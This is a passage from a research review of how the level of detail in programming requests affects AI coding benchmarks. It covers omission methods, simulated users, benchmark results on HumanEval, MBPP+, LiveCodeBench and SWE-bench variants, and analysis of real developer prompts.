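In the tracker, the name `expenses.py` has a criticality of 1, because every test fails without it, and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The exit code has a criticality of 0.5, because getting it wrong fails only one test, and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Printing money totals with two decimals also has a criticality of 0.5, but its guessability is 1, because most programmers would do it anyway. Its priority is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, and removing that requirement would barely test anything.

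A guessability of 0.5 means that an agent could find the detail, for example by listing the files in the folder, if it has the tools to do so. If the folder holds an old expense file with the same columns, the column order scores 0.5 for an agent with tools and 0 for a single model call. An evaluator comparing architectures therefore needs a separate guessability score for each one. Otherwise, two versions that look equally vague may omit very different amounts of information that the tested systems can't recover.

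Once LHAW has chosen a piece of information, it can delete it, replace it with vague language or replace it with a generic phrase. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a request to format a spreadsheet, in which the header cells must be sky blue (#87CEEB) and all values horizontally centred:

| Method | Header colour | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Change the background color of top-header cells" | "Make sure all cell values are in their cells" |
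| Vague language | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic phrase | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |

All of these versions have flaws. Deletion left an instruction with no actual request, which could alert a system that something is missing. The vague wording still reveals that the colour is blue and the values are centred. In all three versions, the model also corrected "make formatting" elsewhere in the original to "make formatting edits", which is harmless here but shows that it changed more than the chosen details.

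The method used to remove details from a task changes the scores. On 233 candidate versions of office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% when details were deleted, 27.5% when they were replaced with generic phrases and 19.2% when they were replaced with vague language. Two benchmarks that remove the same details by different methods are therefore not equally hard.

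### Deletion, rewriting by a model and rewriting by people

Deletion is the easiest method to audit, because the evaluator can compare the two texts line by line. But it can leave awkward gaps in sentences, whereas a real person who omits a detail writes a complete sentence without it. Rewriting the whole request makes it more natural but introduces more unintended changes.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) kept fairly tight control over how a model rewrote tasks. They identified six categories of information in bug reports, such as error messages, steps to reproduce the fault and the expected behaviour. GPT-5 then recorded which categories each of 500 GitHub issues contained, and rewrote each issue three times, leaving out a different random selection of categories each time. They checked 50 of the 1,500 results by hand to see whether the chosen categories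 were gone, the others were intact and the text still read like a real issue. On a sample of 700, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the original issues to 23.7% with the rewritten ones.

The rewriting prompt has two weaknesses. It includes the tests and the reference solution, so details that were never in the original issue could end up in the rewrite. It also lets GPT-5 describe error information and expected behaviour vaguely where removing them fully would sound unnatural, whereas links and references must be removed completely, so "removed" means somewhat different things for different categories.

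Looser instructions give the model far more discretion. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses a prompt to have a model make a detailed query much vaguer, keeping "at most one key detail". Given the specific tracker prompt, a model could keep the monthly totals on one attempt and the CSV file on the next. Both results follow the instruction, but the first reads like a user's request and the second like a programming exercise.

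People are slower, but they can judge what a real requester would know and mention. A product manager might ask for monthly totals but probably wouldn't ask for exit code 2. Human judgement is biased too, since experts tend to write their preferred method into the prompt or leave out what seems obvious to them, as the fly prompts show. For a few dozen tasks, it is probably best for a person to choose the requirements, a model to draft the text and a second person to check the draft against the requirements.

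*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) takes colloquial rewriting furthest. Its 260 tasks cover coding, web development, office work and security, and are based on real code changes, known security flaws and business scenarios. Every request is short and informal, like a message from a colleague. The 80 coding requests are written as if by a developer, an algorithm engineer, a product manager, a tester or someone in operations. The requests routinely leave out which file to change, what exact format to use and how to handle unusual cases. The agent has to work these out from the project's files, without searching the web or asking the user.

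In one task, a product manager asks whether a new version of a checkout page sells better and adds "don't count purchases that happen long afterward". Stronger models applied a time limit after each customer saw the page and excluded later purchases, while weaker ones wrote code that ran without errors but counted every purchase. Average scores on product-analytics tasks ranged from 0.08 to 1.00 across models, which suggests that the informal wording tests how well a system interprets a request.

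Other tasks seem to test something less useful. Some models wrote code that behaved correctly but lost most of the marks because it used a different function name or output format from the one the tests required. Unless the project's files show which name or format to use, such a failure is weak evidence of how well the model understood the colleague.

Each task comes with only the informal request, so the benchmark cannot measure how much informal wording lowers scores or which systems it affects most. The rankings depend on the harness. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 72.9 to 71.5 in Tencent's own harness, but trailed it by 76.6 to 77.1 in Claude Code. These differences are small, and without a detailed version of the same tasks, readers cannot tell whether vague wording contributed to them.

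### Checking that nothing else changed

An agent may still be able to infer a detail removed from the request. In Huang and colleagues' sales-report task, the full request names the data source to trust and the reduced versions do not. But the tool list still includes `task_read_primary_data`, which they acknowledge is a clue. The reduced requests also still forbid using "adjacent or archive context" as the main source, so an agent can find the right one by elimination.

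To catch such leaks, their construction rules call for comparing the full and reduced versions across the request and the tools' names, descriptions, input formats, outputs and error messages. They also record every change in a note stored outside the folder the agent can read.

A leftover `test_expenses.py` in the tracker's folder would reveal the program's name, and an old `expenses.csv` would reveal the columns. An agent that opens these files effectively gets a semi-vague prompt, while a single model call gets the vague one. Leaving such details in the files on purpose, as Toolathlon does, is reasonable as long as the evaluator records which details are there and doesn't describe the result as a difference in understanding.

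The rewriting can also add instructions. In a meeting-scheduling task from Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the full request forbids opening certain protected files. One reduced version drops this rule and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". If the agent then opens the files, the cause may be the missing rule or the added instruction. Across all tasks, the versions with missing constraints had a success rate of 0.0%. The benchmark's rules for writing these versions allow such additions, so the missing constraints may not account for the whole drop.

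Tone also changes easily between versions. *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design* (2026) generates software requirements at three levels of difficulty, each in a different voice. A computer science professor sets the easiest in precise academic language. The middle level comes from an anxious startup executive who mentions a tight budget and a team of interns, and the hardest comes from a researcher who proposes something close to physically impossible. The voices add variety, but if a system does worse at the middle level, evaluators can't tell whether the harder problem, the missing detail or the nervous tone caused it.

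The tracker's vague version is chattier than the other two. The evaluator can match their tone by changing it to "Write something to keep track of my spending". If the evaluator also wants chatty requests, the specific prompt needs a chatty version too, as in Kim and colleagues' *RealSWE*.

A second model can do part of the checking. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrites bug reports without changing their meaning, to test whether models have memorised the originals. One model rewrites each report, and another checks that it still contains every constraint that defines the task, sending it back for repair if it doesn't. For a semi-vague prompt, the checker needs the table of requirements so that it can find any that were removed by mistake and any that were meant to be removed but can still be inferred.

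### Testing the versions on real systems

Reading a prompt does not reveal whether a missing detail matters, because a system may guess or find the detail. LHAW therefore runs agents several times on each reduced version, or variant, and sorts the variants by the results. A run's end state is the list of checkpoints it passed and failed.

| Class | Result of the runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails |
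| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states |
| Benign | Every run succeeds and ends in the same state |
| New task | Every run fails in the same way, and a model acting as judge finds that all of them did what the reduced request asked |

Pu and colleagues discard variants in the last class, such as the request for users that lost its age range. The judge classifies a variant as a new task only if all runs reach the same answer without assuming anything beyond the prompt. This catches a variant that is clear but asks for something different. It would probably miss the vague tracker prompt, because the runs might produce quite different programs. The judge would then classify that prompt as outcome-critical, even if users would have been happy with any of the programs, so repeated runs cannot show whether such an open prompt is still the same task.

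The finished set has 285 variants from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code projects.

| Source | Original tasks | Variants | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 100 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| TheAgentCompany | 13 | 85 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
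| SWE-Bench Pro | 75 | 100 | 31 | 34 | 35 |

All the variants come from deleting one or two pieces of information. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues started from tasks that all three of their reference models had solved at least once in three attempts. Full success was too rare in TheAgentCompany to use the same rule, so they took the 13 tasks on which models passed at least half the checkpoints on average. Starting from tasks that systems can do is sensible, because if a system already fails the specific version, its score can't drop on the vague one.

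The researchers chose the proportions in the table. Of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks, and the researchers sampled from these to get closer to the mix they wanted. The average fall in scores therefore depends partly on that mix and is not an estimate of how much harm a typical omission does.

The classes also depend on which system does the runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the variants classed as outcome-critical and all of the divergent and benign ones, as would be expected if its own runs had been used to sort them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants. Chance also affects the classes, because a system that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three runs in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and then appear unable to do the task.

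When comparing architectures, the evaluator should therefore not sort the variants with only one of the competing systems. If a single agent does the sorting, the outcome-critical class will consist of the variants that agent happened to fail. A team of agents would then look better on those variants even if the two were equally good overall. Sorting with several architectures and scoring them on fresh runs avoids most of this bias.

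### LHAW's results with a simulated user

Pu and colleagues ran each variant with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. The user was a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, that had the original request and a list of what was missing. Averaged over the models, the share of variants solved at least once in three attempts was as follows:

| Source | Original request | Reduced request | Reduced request with user |
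|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas and much less on TheAgentCompany. Pu and colleagues suggest that a missing detail can cause further failures once work has begun, and that a later answer does not undo them. Many of the questions were also poor, most often because they bundled several questions into one.

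On SWE-Bench Pro, the user changed which model came first:

| Model | Original | Reduced | Reduced with user | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 went from joint last on the reduced requests to first when the models could ask a user questions, because it was the only model that asked often. Some of its 22-point gain is probably an artefact. If its own runs were used to sort the variants, some ended up in the outcome-critical class through bad luck, and it would have solved a few of those on a second try without asking. The models also got an extra instruction with the tool, which included the sentence "This task may be missing critical information," so the gain reflects that warning as well as the user's answers.

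Models asked fewer questions when told that the user was busy. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, and its average checkpoint score rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed, it asked 124 questions, less than half as many, and gained 16.7 points, about nine fewer.

LHAW comes closest to comparing architectures in a test of four ways of organising GPT-5.2's work on TheAgentCompany. The simplest let the model act directly through code. The others made it reason before each action, review its own work, or write a plan first. Without a user, the simple agent solved 33.8% of variants and the other three solved between 28.4% and 31.3%. The planning agent asked questions in 80% of runs and the simple one in 73%.

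On outcome-critical variants with a user, the four scored between 17.5% and 18.4%. All four figures match seven successes out of 38 to 40 variants, so there is no real difference between them, although the paper presents the two highest as an advantage for planning and self-review. The test also covered only reduced requests, so it cannot measure an interaction effect.

### Keeping "semi-vague" consistent across tasks

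If "semi-vague" meant removing any two requirements, the resulting prompts could differ greatly in difficulty. A program written from a tracker prompt that lacks the rounding rule and the exit code might fail two tests, while one written from a prompt that lacks the program's name and its commands might fail all of them.

LHAW's results have the same problem. On MCP-Atlas, the models solved 75–92% of the variants that lacked context, but there were only about a dozen of these, and 31–37% of those that lacked a constraint. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of variants with one deletion and 38.7% of those with two, while GPT-5.2's rate fell only from 44.7% to 40.3%. MCP-Atlas contributed one variant per task, so the single and double deletions come from different tasks, and the effect of a second deletion cannot be separated from differences in task difficulty.

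Three precautions help. The first is to nest the versions of each task, as in Zi and colleagues' ordered programming prompts, so that the vague prompt contains nothing that the semi-vague one lacks. The second is to define the middle level by the kind of information it keeps and apply that definition to every task before running any system. For example, a semi-vague prompt could keep every feature a user would name and omit all file names, formats and unusual cases. The third is to publish each task's table of requirements, with the number of checked requirements that each version states and the number that a system could recover from the files. A benchmark can then include two tasks whose semi-vague versions state 4 of 14 and 11 of 14 checked requirements, and readers can see that the scores reflect different levels of vagueness.

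## How much detail changes scores on short programming tasks

When the task is a single function or a small program, cutting detail usually lowers scores, but the measured drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. On a benchmark with short prompts, deleting one requirement lowers most models' scores by 5 to 15 points. On a benchmark with long prompts that repeat important details, such a deletion lowers scores by at most 4 points and occasionally raises them. Rewriting a short prompt to make it incomplete or ambiguous reduces scores by 12 to 44 points.

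Most of these tests use a bare model in a single call. Unless stated otherwise, each score is the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt.

### Adding detail until scores stop rising

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 short Python problems. Each gives the model a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a brief description. ParEval consists of scientific coding problems. Zi and colleagues used two 60-problem parts of it, one for ordinary C++ and one for OpenMP, which spreads work over several processor cores.

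They wrote 41 versions of every prompt. The barest had only the signature and any code needed to support it. For the fullest, GPT-4.1 described a correct solution step by step. The versions in between were summaries of the fullest prompt, with limits of 10 to 200 words, or copies of it with paragraphs or sentences removed. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored as follows:

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
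|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Benchmark's original prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Fullest prompt | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, a 100-word summary scored about as well as the original prompt, and the fullest prompt scored slightly worse than the 200-word summary. On OpenMP problems, scores rose with every addition to the prompt.

The 30-point rise on OpenMP probably overstates what a specific prompt adds. The fullest prompts also describe the algorithm, so the score partly measures how well a model turns a description of code back into code. Zi and colleagues also edited or regenerated 25 of the 120 ParEval prompts because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did not do well enough with them. These changes raise that model's score on the fullest version.

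The model solved almost half of the OpenMP problems even without a description, presumably because function names such as `prefixSum` reveal what the code should do. Deleting the description doesn't make a prompt vague if the function name is still informative.

As the summaries grew longer, more of them covered the function's main behaviour, its inputs and outputs, unusual cases and the steps of the solution. Zi and colleagues call such details key drivers of the improvement, but did not add or remove them one at a time, so any one of them may not have contributed to it.

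Larger models did better at every level of detail, and extra detail changed the gap between models much less than it changed their scores. On OpenMP problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B led the 1.5-billion-parameter version by 36.7 points with the original prompts and by 33.8 points with prompts containing four fifths of the paragraphs in the most detailed versions. The models are from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and none of the later studies below repeats the full range of prompts on newer models.

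BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, allows a simpler comparison. According to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), each task comes both as a detailed description, with parameter types and usage examples, and as a short, human-like request. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that the benchmark's developers found scores fell by 8.5% on average with the short requests.

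### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 write three flawed versions of each description in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python problems. They tested seven models, all now old: GPT-4 and two sizes each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, repeated the MBPP part with newer models on MBPP+, a 378-task version with more thorough tests.

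| Description | HumanEval, average of seven older models | MBPP, average of seven older models | MBPP+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP+, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% | 79.7% | 75.8% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% | 39.1% | 32.7% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% | 12.9% | 11.2% |

The newer models solved far more of the original tasks and lost more points when the descriptions got worse. So better coding ability didn't remove the effect, at least up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. Richter and Papadakis also tested Qwen3-32B and got very similar results. For incomplete descriptions, their scores for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini are identical at all four sample sizes, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

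The contradictory versions add a conflicting instruction instead of leaving one out, so they don't belong on a scale of detail. The other two sets also mix several changes. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version drops the word "triangular", and a model wrote a function that takes the base area as an input, which would be sensible for a different request. The ambiguous version describes a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", so it changes the phrasing as well as the content.

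Five researchers judged 85% of the rewritten descriptions natural, and the team corrected the rest. The prompts were still deliberately damaged, so the drops in score are probably larger than ordinary omissions would cause. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to missing information. Larbi and colleagues point out that models may have seen the original problems in training, and that new wording makes a memorised solution harder to recall.

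Missing detail can also change which model scores higher. On the original MBPP descriptions, GPT-4 scored 38.6% and CodeLlama-7B scored 31.9%. On the incomplete descriptions, GPT-4 scored 10.4% and CodeLlama-7B scored 19.6%, a shift of 15.9 percentage points in CodeLlama-7B's favour. GPT-4 ran through its public interface with default settings while the other models ran locally, so the set-up may account for part of this shift.

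In *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) tested slightly larger programs. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the requirements for four small Java games, and the resulting programs generally passed fewer tests as more defects were added to the requirements. Defects of grammar, word choice and meaning did about equal harm. This does not mean that grammar matters as much as content, because the categories overlap. One "grammatical" defect turns a rule for even dice counts other than 2 into a rule for all even counts, which contradicts the separate rule for 2. A "word choice" defect replaces the number of points needed to win with "sufficient to win".

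### When the rest of the prompt repeats the missing detail

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, compared HumanEval with 1,055 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They made three kinds of change to the prompts and tested ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

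| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

They attribute this to redundancy. HumanEval prompts are short, with descriptions averaging 231 characters. LiveCodeBench prompts include a full description, a list of constraints, the input and output formats and several worked examples, and these often repeat one another.

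In one LiveCodeBench task, the goal is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The reduced version omits "distinct positive" but keeps an example in which n = 5, k = 4 and the answer is 18. With repeats, five ones would sum to 5, and with negative numbers, there would be no smallest sum. The answer of 18 fits only 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, so a careful reader can recover both missing words.

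The same would happen with the expense tracker if its prompt included a sample run in which `add 4.125 food` saves 4.13. Deleting the rounding rule would then remove less information, although the sample would also fit a program that always rounds up.

Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation. The averages combine tasks that a model stopped solving after the change with tasks that it started solving, and HumanEval leaves strong models almost no room for gains. For Claude Sonnet 4, removing one constraint had these effects:

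| | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with the original prompt | 157 | about 540 |
| Of these, no longer solved | 19 (12%) | 69 (13%) |
| Tasks failed with the original prompt | 7 | about 515 |
| Of these, newly solved | 3 | 54 |

Claude Sonnet 4 lost about one in eight of its solved tasks on both benchmarks, so the richer prompts in LiveCodeBench did not visibly reduce its losses. Its net change on LiveCodeBench was small because it also solved tasks it had previously failed. GPT-5-mini lost 11% of its solved tasks on HumanEval and 19% on LiveCodeBench, assuming that the results labelled "GPT-4o-mini", a model the study did not test, belong to it. The results for the eight open models fit the redundancy account better, because each model lost a smaller share of its solved tasks on LiveCodeBench (9–21% across the models) than on HumanEval (17–33%).

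Some of the new successes are probably chance, since any change to a prompt can change the result on a borderline task. Akli and colleagues argue that others are real, because a constraint can suggest a wrong method. In one task about visiting every city on a road network, the prompt gives 10⁹ as the maximum road length. A model given that limit used the longest single road where the formula needs the longest path, and answered 14 instead of 11. It used the right method when the limit was removed. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 54 new successes, they attribute 21 to better code for reading the input and 19 to dropping an algorithm that the constraint had suggested. They inferred these causes from reading the programs afterwards and describe the study as exploratory.

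The contrast between the two benchmarks holds for newer models. When Richter and Papadakis reused these reduced prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B lost 5.0 to 12.7 points on HumanEval but 2.3 to 2.9 on 182 recent LiveCodeBench problems.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second study of LiveCodeBench, also supports the redundancy explanation. Two doctoral students deleted details from 419 tasks and checked that a reader could not reliably recover them from the rest of the prompt. All the models tested then did much worse. The deletions were also larger than Akli and colleagues', with more than half of the tasks losing two or three details, but the recoverability check is the most obvious difference between the two methods. To judge how much a deletion will matter, an evaluator can check whether the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt, especially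 in the examples.

### Agreement on a wrong reading

Richter and Papadakis found that models often give the same wrong answer to an unclear prompt every time, so an evaluator cannot reliably find unclear prompts by running each one several times and looking for varied answers. They had each model write ten programs per task and compared how the programs behaved on the test inputs. On 23–55% of MBPP+ tasks with flawed descriptions, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. With the original descriptions, this happened on 10–11% of tasks.

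One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the tests expected the largest whole number. The request allows both readings, but the model's answers don't reveal this ambiguity.

Ten matching answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. If an alternative reading has probability ε of appearing in any one answer, the chance of missing it k times in a row is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance below δ, an evaluator needs

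k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

With δ = 0.05, ten matching answers rule out only alternatives that would appear at least 26% of the time. Ruling out those that appear 1% of the time takes about 300 answers.

### Grading every version against the simplest prompt

Unlike the studies above, *Vibe Coding Ate My Homework* (Barbour, 2026) found that more detailed requests led to slightly lower scores. Barbour wrote five simple Python tasks at three levels of technical depth: a conversational request, a fuller description in everyday language and a description in programming terms. Four small models (Phi-4, Gemma, Mistral and a Qwen coding model) attempted each version once, with one retry if the program crashed. Language models did most of the grading, and Barbour then checked their verdicts by hand.

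| Request | Passed, automatic grading | Passed, after manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Fuller, everyday language | 16 of 20 | 17 of 19 |
| Technical | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

After the manual check, the top and bottom rows differ by only two runs, so the test does not establish that technical detail hurts.

The grading method also limits what the test could find. Barbour had every program judged against the conversational request, so that the technical versions would not face a stricter standard. This makes the pass marks comparable, but a program gets no credit for meeting the extra requirements. If the programs from all three tracker prompts were judged against "I need something to keep track of my spending", one that broke the rounding rule would pass even under the specific prompt. Extra detail could then raise scores only by making the basic goal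 clearer, and it would still give the model more to misread.

All three of Barbour's versions are specific by this report's definitions, because even the conversational one states everything the grader checks. The test therefore measures the effect of added technical instructions and provides little evidence about the effect of missing information.

The choice may also have caused some grading errors. Five of the seven correct programs that the automatic graders rejected came from technical requests. Barbour suspects that stray data in the execution records caused these errors. Another possibility is that some programs followed technical instructions that the graders did not have.

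Larbi, Akli, Richter and their colleagues instead graded the code from every prompt version with tests written for the original task, so code based on a reasonable reading of a vague prompt could fail. Much of the disagreement between these studies and Barbour's comes from that choice, because grading against the full task tends to make missing detail look harmful, while Barbour's grading against the simplest request tends to make added detail look useless.

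### What changes when the system can run its code

A bare model has only the prompt to work from, so the drop in its score is a poor guide to how much an agent's or a team's score would drop. Sometimes an agent would clearly do better. The road problem's prompt includes the example whose answer is 11, so an agent that ran its program on that example would see 14 and could look for the mistake. Deleting the misleading constraint might then make no difference to the agent's score.

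In other cases, running the code would not show that it was wrong. In Larbi and colleagues' study, at least 95% of GPT-4's HumanEval programs ran without crashing under every type of description, even the contradictory one, where only 6.7% were correct.

Generating many programs and choosing among them would not recover much of the score lost to ambiguity. On the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0% with one program and 52.1% with at least one of 25. A system that always picked a correct program whenever there was one would therefore gain 8.1 points on these tasks, compared with 5.5 on the originals. Majority voting would gain less, because the programs are often based on the same misreading of the task.

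*RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of two architectures. Models wrote automatic tests for three web services from 106 requirements, each in a precise and a vague version. The precise version lists the steps, relevant parameters and expected results, while the vague one gives only the aim and general outcome. The score is the share of 228 deliberately introduced faults that the tests catch.

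With a single model call, ten models scored between 13% and 92% on the precise requirements. They typically scored 26 to 40 points lower on the vague versions, where the strongest models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 49–54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 92% on the precise versions, so the vague versions removed most of its measured advantage.

Kogler and colleagues then put the same models in a loop. The system ran its test against the service, a second call to the model judged the result, and the first call revised the test if necessary, for up to three rounds. On vague requirements, this raised GPT-5 Nano from 51% to 80% and GPT-5 Mini from 51% to 75%. On precise ones, the gains were generally much smaller, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing. GPT-5 Nano already scored above 80% on precise requirements with one call, so the loop could add less than 20 points there, compared with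 29 on vague ones. The difference between these gains (the interaction effect) is therefore at least 9 points, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%.

The loop had an advantage because it could run against a correct service. When the service already contained one of the faults, the models tended to treat the faulty behaviour as intended. GPT-5 Nano's loop then scored about 60% on vague requirements, still higher than the single call, but it scored lower than the single call on precise ones. Three other models also did better on precise requirements with a single call than with a loop that ran against a faulty service.

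*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found a similar effect on MBPP. On average, tests that models wrote from weakened task descriptions alone caught more faults than tests they wrote when they could see the code under test.

*RESTestBench* covers only three services and one kind of loop, and each loop run cost roughly two to four times as much as a single call. Its tasks also differ from most short programming problems because the system can query a running service to find fields and error codes that the requirement leaves out. An agent solving a HumanEval problem can run its function on any examples in the prompt, but it has nowhere to look up a rule that the prompt omits.

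## How real users' requests change scores on repository tasks

On a repository task, a system works on a whole software project, so the project's files can supply details that the request leaves out. The best-known repository tasks come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them. A system receives the issue text and the project as it was before the fix. Its resolution rate is the share of tasks on which its change passes the tests.

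People write GitHub issues for maintainers they may never have met, often in a template with headings for the software version and the steps to reproduce a fault. Requests to a coding agent look different, and evaluators can now measure the difference because some developers publish their sessions.

### What developers type

The main public source is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs their work with coding agents. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. Questions about existing code made up 18.2% of prompts, while writing new code and debugging made up 12.1% each, so a benchmark of repairs and new features covers only part of what developers use agents for. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure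 after roughly 46% of prompts, so the opening request often contains only part of the specification.

Kim and colleagues built RealSWE from an early snapshot of 5,851 sessions. They took only the first message of each session, because a SWE-bench task consists of one message. Of these, they kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. Users had not written most of the 1,589. Language models had produced 542, including 523 plans from Claude Code's plan mode, and other tools had inserted 273. Removing these and 56 others, such as messages containing only a link, left 718 prompts written by people.

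Leaving out the plans makes sense in a study of how people write, but users had presumably asked for those 523 plans and then passed them back to the agent to carry out. In those sessions, the user may have typed something vague, but the agent started coding from a detailed document. Depending on the harness, the prompt a person writes can therefore differ a lot from the one used in the coding step.

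GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each prompt into types of information. Suppose the expense tracker has a bug and the problem statement is "the tracker saves 4.125 as 4.12". The table shows what else a request might contain, and how often real prompts and the tasks in two SWE-bench sets, Verified and Pro, contained it:

| Information | Example for the tracker | Real prompts | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
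| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | "It should save 4.13" | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps (bug fixes) | "Run `add 4.125 food`, then open the file" | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment (bug fixes) | "Python 3.13 on Ubuntu" | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests) | "I want totals by category so I can plan a budget" | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Other information (bug fixes) | A link to an earlier discussion | 26.9% | 47.8% |
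| Other information (feature requests) | The date of the request | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real prompts, 88% contained a problem statement either alone or with information from the bottom two rows, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. The wording of real prompts was mostly casual (87%), while that of benchmark tasks was mostly formal (94%).

These prompts come from early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues warn that the data may not represent other users. About 16% of sessions in the September version come from Entire's own repository. The first release, which was about the size of Kim and colleagues' snapshot, covered only 205 repositories. Developers working on private company code may write quite different prompts.

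### Why benchmark requests are so detailed

Some benchmark requests contain more information than the original issue. For SWE-bench Pro, engineers added a list of requirements to each task and, in some cases, a description of the interface. These additions prevent code that works from failing only because its function names differ from those in the tests.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) shows how such additions can reveal too much. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent has to give Ansible, a tool for managing servers, a function that detects a computer's language settings. To match the tests, the agent needs the function's name, file and inputs. A language model that had seen the reference solution wrote a fuller hint, which also names the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. This hint is thirteen times as long and gives away much of the solution.

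The paper's alternative is to reveal a new name only if the solution defines it and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the solution uses it. On 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, this rule revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 69.5% of the tasks. Broader rules revealed an average of 4.8 to 17.2 names per task, and the model resolved 70.2–72.5%. The difference is at most four tasks, with one run per task, so most of the extra names seem to have added little. An evaluator who wants a realistic request can therefore write a short one and separately supply the few names the tests depend on.

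### How scores fell on RealSWE

Similarly, Kim and colleagues' RealSWE merged the added requirements of SWE-bench Pro tasks with the issue text before splitting the combined text into fields, but gave the agent the interface description unchanged, as a separate document. This keeps some of the naming failures out of the results.

The researchers needed tasks that contained every field, so that they could remove any of them. Of 1,229 tasks, 403 qualified, including 101 that had lacked only environment details, which the researchers added from the test container. After quality checks, they kept 381 tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). GPT-5.4 assigned the original sentences to fields without rewriting them, then rephrased them in the casual, imperative style of the real prompts. Each task became a set of requests with the same tests and reference fix.

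For the main comparison, every request was reduced to a problem statement, plus other information in about a quarter of cases. One request reads in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." Seven models attempted the original and realistic versions three times each in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line.

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, feature requests |
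|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
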